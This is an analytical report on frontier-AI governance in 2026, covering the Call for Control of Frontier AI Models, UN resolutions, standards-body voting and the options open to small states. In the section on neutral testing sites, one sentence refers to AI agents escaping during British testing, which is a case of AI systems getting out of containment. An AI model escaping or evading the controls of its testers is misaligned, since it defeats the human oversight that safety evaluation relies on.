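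The Wall Street Journal's *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre then texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, asking him to join. Støre said Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Macron's government was also asking the Security Council to take up AI.

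On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a two-page statement, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Støre said development of the most advanced models had to proceed at a pace that kept them under control.

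The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two names on the list because its president and prime minister both signed.

- The Nordic and Baltic signatories were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia.
- Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain signed from the rest of Europe.
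- Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined from Asia and the Middle East.
- Kenya, South Africa, Australia and Canada completed the list.

Half of these countries have fewer than 10 million people. None is in Latin America, although Costa Rica had been active in the UN's work on AI. The statement stayed open to other leaders, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, already counted 21 countries. She noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, the coalition lacked the two governments that could directly give orders to most frontier developers.

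Leaders could agree to the statement in a few days partly because they did not have to change a law or pay for anything, and their diplomats did not have to negotiate with the countries most likely to object. It was also a good week to publish because many heads of government were travelling to New York for the General Assembly.

### What the Call asks for

The statement makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
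- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

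The statement's request for mandatory testing goes further than anything the US government has accepted, but it is addressed to companies, and only governments can make testing compulsory. The statement does not ask governments to pass a law requiring it. The European Commission and the EU members on the list already have such a law. Most of the others could make tests a condition of sale or of public contracts.

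The request for expertise in every region probably helped attract Kenya and South Africa. The text also says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. In the UN consultations earlier that year, governments had ranked help building their own capacity above safety, so a statement about danger alone would have appealed to fewer of them.

The proposed institution would perform three of the four tasks of oversight, but it would call a meeting rather than compel compliance. Even a meeting can be useful. In 2022 Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, persuaded the General Assembly to meet within ten days whenever a permanent member of the Security Council uses its veto. Permanent members have kept their vetoes and still use them, but they can now expect a public debate each time. If a developer built a dangerous model, a similar rule for AI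 would save governments from arguing about whether to meet.

The rule would work only if someone had the authority to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The Call does not say who that would be, or where the thresholds should lie. A developer that kept its best model internal could cross a threshold without any other government knowing, unless the institution had a right to inspect. The statement asks states only to "explore" creating the institution, so its signatories have not committed to giving it that right.

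### What followed, and what was already under way

Several of the ideas in the Call were already circulating before Støre sent his message. Semafor reported from the G7 summit in June that leaders and companies had discussed a forum for AI standards. Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board coordinates financial regulators without a treaty. By September, Carney was proposing a "technology stability" body for AI. Tanner and colleagues recorded that the UN's scientific panel had already published its first report and that the Global Dialogue had met.

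| Event | What was happening before 21 September | What the Call probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | France had asked the Council to take up AI | A joint position two days earlier, but not the meeting itself |
| Nordic-Baltic priorities for 2027, 6 November | Nordic and Baltic ministers already cooperated on digital policy | A direct follow-up, according to the Norwegian government |
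| Paris Call, 9 November | The Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the talks in Évian | A mention in the text, and perhaps some signatures |
| British-Norwegian statement on AI, 12 November | A strategic partnership since 2024 | Unclear, since the statement does not mention the Call |
| Britain's G20 plan, 30 November | Burnham spoke of brokering an agreement in the week of the Call | Possible supporters inside the G20 |

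The Élysée's text of the Paris Call lists the Norwegian-Finnish statement among several efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. The listing shows that the French hosts wanted to connect the two, but it doesn't show that the earlier statement changed the Paris declaration. Both texts call for independent evaluation and shared information on incidents, which the G7's Hiroshima code and the Security Council's guests had also covered. Of the nine states that signed in Paris, five had signed the earlier statement: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other 15 signatories of the September statement did not sign in Paris, so Norway and Finland had not created a group that continued to act together.

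The agreement with Britain is more practical. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments plan for Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, to share methods of testing AI. They also want to exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. This could help Norway, which has no seat of its own in the international network of testing institutes. But the statement creates no legal obligations, and most of its other plans concern computing, defence and research.

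The Call may matter most for the G20. Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and the European Union, all G20 members, signed it. With Britain, France and Japan, which signed in Paris, the signatories include eight of the G20's 19 countries. The G20 works by consensus, so they could not outvote the United States or China, but Britain would have allies in arguing for common rules.

Carney did not think the autumn's declarations had solved the problem. Euronews published *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) on 18 November, nine days after Canada had signed the Paris Call as well.

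### Who wrote the UN's AI resolution

The General Assembly usually asks two ambassadors to facilitate a difficult resolution. They consult the other governments, write successive drafts and decide when a compromise is ready. Lupel and colleagues describe how Sweden and Zambia did this for the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, then worked with Spain to facilitate the August 2025 resolution that created both. Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan, had already done similar work as president of a UN conference on small arms in 2024.

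Facilitators influence a resolution through the details that most delegations have no time to work out, though any government may object to what they write. The resolution limits the panel to two members of any one nationality or affiliation, so American and Chinese experts cannot fill most of its 40 seats. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without recommending any, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Those restrictions made the resolution easier for large states to accept but weakened the panel.

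The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The United States could not stop the panel from starting work, as it could have in a body that requires consensus, but it can still refuse to give the panel any information.

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. Its main result is a summary by the chairs, not a negotiated declaration, so the chairs have some say over which proposals carry over to the next meeting, in New York in May 2027. If the summary gives incident reporting its own heading, for example, the subject is harder to leave off the agenda there. Chairs who used the summary to promote their own government's policy would soon lose the trust that makes the role useful.

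Small countries on the Security Council can also shape its agenda, because the presidency rotates among members every month. Estonia, which other governments already considered an expert on cybersecurity, used its turn in 2021 to hold the Council's first formal meeting on the subject. Bahrain and Latvia, which both signed the Call, are members of the Council until the end of 2027.

### Norway and Switzerland in 2027

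Norway will chair digital cooperation among the five Nordic and three Baltic countries in 2027. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced in Copenhagen on 6 November that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority. His ministry said it would follow up the Call.

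The chair can choose subjects and prepare proposals, but it cannot bind the other seven governments or any developer. It could seek support for the Call from Sweden and Lithuania, the only two of the eight countries that did not sign at its launch. The eight could also share a secure site for testing models. Their ministers already agree that the region relies too heavily on a few providers of digital services, and they have discussed buying cloud connectivity together. If they also bought AI together, they could ask suppliers for evidence of safety tests. Norway has not yet published a plan for any of this, and it has other priorities for the year, including digital security.

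Switzerland is to host the next international AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. A host shapes a summit by sending the invitations, choosing the theme and usually writing the first draft of the declaration. Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit and focused it on risk, and India later shifted the focus to access in New Delhi. Switzerland can decide whether to make safety the central topic again.

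Geneva is a practical place for the summit. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, is based there and runs a large annual AI conference. The city also hosted the first Global Dialogue, so most governments already have diplomats there who follow the subject. Switzerland did not sign the Paris Call, or the September statement at its launch. That may help it with Washington and Beijing, which have little reason to see it as part of a rival group. But a host that needs both of them to sign will be under pressure to weaken the text, and the summit may then produce another non-binding declaration.

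### Are such texts only symbolic?

On the day of the launch, an interviewer for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Micaelsen what an appeal changes, and he acknowledged that the question was fair. He told Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier. This is a good reason for Norway to try, but it doesn't show that the effort will succeed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned whether global rules could ever be effective without the United States and China.

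The Call is not binding. Like other soft law, it could also help governments appear to act. A government that has signed three declarations in a year may find it easier to delay a law that an American developer would dislike.

The treaties on nuclear weapons and cluster munitions also grew out of non-binding texts, but governments backed those texts with further work. The Oslo declaration of 2007 had a deadline less than two years away, a series of conferences and a core group that prepared the drafts. Aiken brought a revised text every autumn until the Assembly adopted one unanimously. The Call has no deadline, no next meeting and nobody in charge of drafting. Norway's plan for 2027 is the closest thing to a follow-up, but it covers only one region.

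Governments also have less time to act on AI. The cluster munitions treaty was fast by diplomatic standards but still took about three and a half years from the Oslo meeting to its entry into force. At the pace the UN panel reported, the length of software tasks AI agents can complete would double six to ten times in that period. An institution designed around 2026 thresholds would need a way to revise them before it opened.

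The signatories could shorten the process by proposing the institution in the General Assembly, where the United States and China have no veto. Twenty countries are only about a tenth of the UN's members, but the vote on the scientific panel suggests that a majority might be possible. A resolution could follow Robinson's example and ask a group of experts to draft a statute for the institution by a fixed date. The United States could vote against it and refuse to take part. But if a serious incident later led it to reconsider, governments would already have a draft and would not have to spend the first year deciding who should write one.

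## How small countries take part in technical standards

Whoever writes the first draft of a technical standard also has an advantage. These standards describe how companies should test, measure or manage a product. Most are voluntary, but governments often refer to them in laws and contracts. Under world trade rules, a country can more easily defend an import requirement if it is based on an international standard. A small country that wants to set safety conditions for AI sold on its territory would therefore benefit from such a standard, and it can help write one without a frontier developer's consent.

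The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, many of them private organisations, and each country has one vote. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat, which organises the work and nominates the chair.

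### From proposal to publication

A country can join the committee as a participating member or as an observer. Participating members must vote on every formal ballot and may send experts to write the drafts. Observers receive the documents and may comment on them. The Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the rulebook for both organisations, set out these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | Who decides |
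|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members consider a new project | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five must supply experts |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | No fixed time | The experts, by consensus |
| Committee draft | Members send comments | 8 to 16 weeks | The chair, who judges whether members agree |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | All national bodies |
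| Final approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | All national bodies |

The consultations and ballots alone take at least 38 weeks if the committee keeps to the usual times. But it can skip the consultation on the committee draft, and it can publish straight after the enquiry if the draft passes and needs no technical changes. It can also publish a technical specification, a less final kind of document, while members are still arguing about a full standard.

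At the committee-draft stage, the chair looks for general agreement, with no sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. A country that objects alone has a right to be heard but no veto. The chair and secretariat decide whether its opposition is important enough to hold up the work.

### How three votes can decide a ballot

A draft passes the enquiry and final ballots if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second count includes votes from countries that took no part in the committee. Both counts exclude abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

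Suppose the committee has 30 participating members and nobody else votes. Twenty-two support a draft on how to report tests for dangerous abilities, five large countries oppose it, and three small countries have not decided.

| The three small countries | For | Against | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vote for | 25 | 5 | 17% | Passes |
| All abstain | 22 | 5 | 19% | Passes |
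| Two vote against, one abstains | 22 | 7 | 24% | Passes |
| All vote against | 22 | 8 | 27% | Fails |

In the last row, 73 per cent of the members support the draft, which is more than two-thirds. It still fails, because eight votes against are more than a quarter of the 30 votes. The draft's supporters need to persuade only one of the three small countries to abstain, so each of the three can ask for a change to the draft in return. They must ask before the ballot opens, because members may not attach conditions to a vote in favour and the committee may not formally discuss a draft during voting.

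The three countries could not block a draft by themselves, and the committee can revise a rejected draft and try again. A country that has never attended a meeting could cast the eighth vote against, but it would need someone who understood the draft well enough to give technical reasons for its vote.

### Drafting, staff time and company experts

The experts have settled most of the text by the time of the enquiry. Observers cannot appoint experts to the working groups, although some partner organisations can, including the OECD and the European Commission. A project can start with experts from only five countries if two-thirds of the voting members approve it, and everyone else then reacts to what those experts write.

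In December 2020 the joint AI committee had 31 participating members, 16 observers and 22 standards under development, according to an archived ISO page. If all 22 standards went through the three ballots, each participating member had to vote 66 times, and should have read the documents before voting. A standards body with one AI specialist could not do this properly. If it misses a ballot, it gets a reminder, and if it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer and has to wait a year to become a participating member again. It could keep its membership by abstaining, but that would not influence the text.

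The convenor who leads a working group may have more influence than a country's vote. Convenors serve terms of up to three years, and the committee can reappoint them without limit. They must set aside their national position, but they guide the discussion and report its results to the committee. A small country with one respected engineer could realistically fill such a post if it funded the engineer's time for several years.

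Large companies can pay for more of experts' time on standards work than most small governments can. The experts officially act in a personal capacity, but an engineer from a company that builds AI will find that company's methods familiar and reasonable. Companies also have knowledge that is needed to write good standards, such as which tests work on a real model, so excluding their engineers would make the standards worse. The practical remedy is to pay for independent experts to work alongside them.

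### European standards and the AI Act

Europe's main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that support the AI Act. Their members are 34 national bodies, including some from countries outside the EU. Norway, for example, can vote on European standards but not on EU laws. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. These standards therefore affect companies much more than ordinary voluntary ones do.

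Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries on the European AI committee and describes heated disputes over its working methods and rules of participation. In reply to an inquiry, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. They advise on what the law means but do not vote or draft.

Outsiders cannot easily find out how many of the committee's experts work for AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominated the work. When it asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them. The EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote to the Commission in April 2026 about the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership, and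 on 27 November she asked it for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint about dominance is plausible but unproven without figures on affiliation.

The standards are also late. Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had been due to complete them by August 2025 but would not finish until 2026. Smith attributed the delay to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in such a large group.

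CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, the bodies could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it reduced the influence of countries that had no expert in the small group and relied on commenting later.

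The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and describes how a provider of high-risk AI should manage quality. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then the EU had already postponed the rules for high-risk AI through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble gives the delayed standards as one of its reasons. A coalition that wrote a law for frontier models and left the details to future standards would risk a similar postponement.

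### Standards that apply to frontier developers

Few existing standards apply to frontier developers, and none of those discussed here limits a model's capabilities. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but not the general-purpose models they are built on. A frontier developer would therefore use EN 18286 only if it also sold a high-risk system. It can follow the EU's Code of Practice for its models, but the Code is not a standard.

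ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. Any company, including a frontier developer, can adopt it. Smith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the AI Act, so a company that follows the standard cannot presume that it complies with EU law. A standard of this kind can be used to check whether a company has a process for managing risk, but a company with an orderly process could still train a dangerous model.

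The evaluation guidance from the international network of testing institutes is closer to what frontier oversight needs, but it isn't an ISO standard either, and ISO does not list the network as a partner organisation. A small country that belonged to both the network and the committee could propose turning the guidance into a standard on how to run and report tests. Regulators could then cite the standard in laws and contracts, though it would not give anyone access to a model.

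### Singapore's programmes

Singapore has about six million people and no leading frontier developer. It has gained influence mainly by providing tools, meetings and documents that other governments find useful.

AI Verify is Singapore's AI testing framework, with free software that companies can use to check their systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Its sister project, Moonshot, tests language models, and the international network of AI safety institutes used it in its first joint exercise. Tools like these can spread without a vote in a standards body, and anyone who runs them adopts some of Singapore's choices about what to measure. But companies decide for themselves whether to use AI Verify and whether to publish the results, so it does not amount to independent verification.

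The Singapore Consensus of 2025 lists priorities for AI safety research in assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them once they are in use. It followed a conference in Singapore whose participants included researchers from the United States and China. Researchers from rival countries could agree on the list fairly easily because it recommends more research and places no limits on anyone. Such meetings are still valuable because China does not belong to the network of testing institutes. American and Chinese scientists who have agreed on what to measure have at least begun the technical part of a verification agreement.

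Singapore also convenes the Digital Forum of Small States, where officials in charge of digital policy compare their problems. The idea dates from 2022, according to allAfrica. Human Resources Online reported that, while the UN was preparing its Global Digital Compact, Singapore invited the UN's entire advisory board on AI to meet there and talk to the Forum of Small States. Small countries could therefore put their case to the board without each sending a delegation abroad.

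RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, fairly described Singapore as positioning itself as an inclusive convenor that helps set norms. But neither AI Verify nor the Consensus has produced clear evidence that this strategy has changed how a frontier developer trains its models.

#### The AI Playbook for Small States

On 30 May 2024 Singapore and Rwanda announced that they would prepare a guide to AI governance for small countries by the end of the year. According to The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states*, the guide would cover how to design, develop, evaluate and use AI systems securely. The two countries launched the guide as the AI Playbook for Small States on 22 September at a UN summit in New York.

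The AI Playbook for Small States collects examples of how members of the Digital Forum have carried out their AI policies. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* lists the difficulties small countries face: little funding, small domestic markets, limited data and too few specialists. Sharing examples helps most with the shortage of specialists, because an official can adapt another country's policy instead of writing one from scratch. Two governments can also prepare a collection of examples much faster than a committee can approve a standard.

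Like the OECD's policy database, the Playbook is limited as evidence because governments described their own practices and had little reason to report failures. It is also mainly about using AI well domestically, so a ministry that wanted to check a frontier developer's safety claims would need different help.

### UNDP's study of eleven countries and territories

*Small States, Big Signals*, published by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) on 6 July 2026, looks more directly at how AI governance works in small countries. It draws on workshops, meetings with interested groups and visits in eleven countries and territories, all of which took part through a UNDP programme on trust and safety in AI. The study does not rank them or recommend one model of regulation.

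UNDP's central finding is that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI outside formal AI policy, when they choose a supplier, agree a contract or install a software update. They often do this without clear guidance or anyone accountable for the result. UNDP concluded that governments should build safeguards into these routine procedures instead of adding a separate layer of rules.

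The point about updates is especially useful for buyers of frontier models. A ministry may test a chatbot carefully before buying it, and the supplier may then replace the model behind it. The ministry's approval would apply to a model it no longer used. A contract could require the supplier to tell the ministry about such a change and let it test again.

The study cannot show how common these problems are among small states, because the participants came from UNDP's own programme and were not a random sample. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that better contracts led to fewer failures. A later UNDP brief on Trinidad and Tobago, one of the eleven, shows that the subject is the use of AI in public services. The study therefore gives good reasons to improve purchasing, but no evidence that a small country's contract can change what happens inside a frontier laboratory.

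### What a small country can supply

Five contributions seem realistic for a government with a small budget and few specialists.

| Contribution | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test languages | Kenya and Singapore joined the institutes' test in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Malay | Reveals weak safeguards in a language, but little about secret or unreleased models |
| Evaluators | An Irish researcher is the nominee to chair the EU's Scientific Panel | An evaluator still needs access to the model, and companies can offer higher pay |
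| Incident reports | Costa Rica suggested reports that governments could use across borders | A government sees mostly what happens on its own territory |
| Procurement conditions | UNDP found that officials already make key decisions in contracts | One small buyer is easy for a large developer to refuse |
| A neutral site | Singapore hosted the UN's advisory board and the conference behind the Consensus | A host can invite governments and developers but cannot make them cooperate |

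Small countries can probably contribute most cheaply by testing AI systems in their own languages and setting procurement conditions, because their governments already have people who speak the languages and negotiate the contracts. Language tests need native speakers to write realistic prompts and check the answers. Several governments could also adopt the same few contract clauses, such as prompt notice of serious incidents and a right to independent testing. A supplier could then meet one set of conditions for all of them, and would lose more business by refusing.

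An incident reporting office can also be small, as long as hospitals, banks and network operators know whom to call and the office describes each incident in terms that others use. The OECD's common format would be enough to start with.

A country can offer a neutral site for a conference much more easily than for dangerous tests. Britain's experience with escaping agents showed that even a well-funded institute can get security wrong. Hosting also doesn't make a country neutral. Estonia hosts NATO's cyber defence centre, which gives it expertise and influence among its allies, but Russia would be very unlikely to accept the centre as an impartial inspector. Singapore or Switzerland would be more suitable for tests that both the United States and China had to trust.

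### Specialising or attending everything

Small countries benefit from specialising mainly because their officials have limited time. A country with three AI officials could send them to a different meeting every week and contribute nothing at any of them. If the same three people spent several years on testing agents in local languages, other governments would begin to ask for their help, and one of the three might become a convenor. Estonia built its reputation in digital government through this kind of long-term concentration, and RSIS credited that reputation with giving the country influence over the use of AI in security and public services.

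The opposing view is that countries that specialize end up improving the details of rules others designed. A country known for language tests may have no say in which abilities count as dangerous or when a developer must stop. It may also discover too late that a general definition excludes the problem it cares about. The faster European procedure illustrates the danger, because a country with no expert already active could not join the small drafting group.

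ISO's membership rules let a country be a participating member of the committees where its experts work and an observer in the others, while keeping its right to vote at the enquiry and final stages in all of them. It could therefore put most of its effort into one subject and still vote against a bad draft in another, as long as someone could write the technical comments.

Several small countries could also divide up the subjects and share their analysis. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries, which already cooperate on digital policy, would be well placed to try this. One country could follow evaluations, another incident reporting and a third the security of model weights. ISO and IEC do not allow proxy voting, so each country's standards body would still have to cast its own vote, but a neighbour that had followed the draft from the beginning could advise it. This would give small countries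 a better chance of influencing the general rules, though governments would still have to agree on any limit that a standard was supposed to measure.
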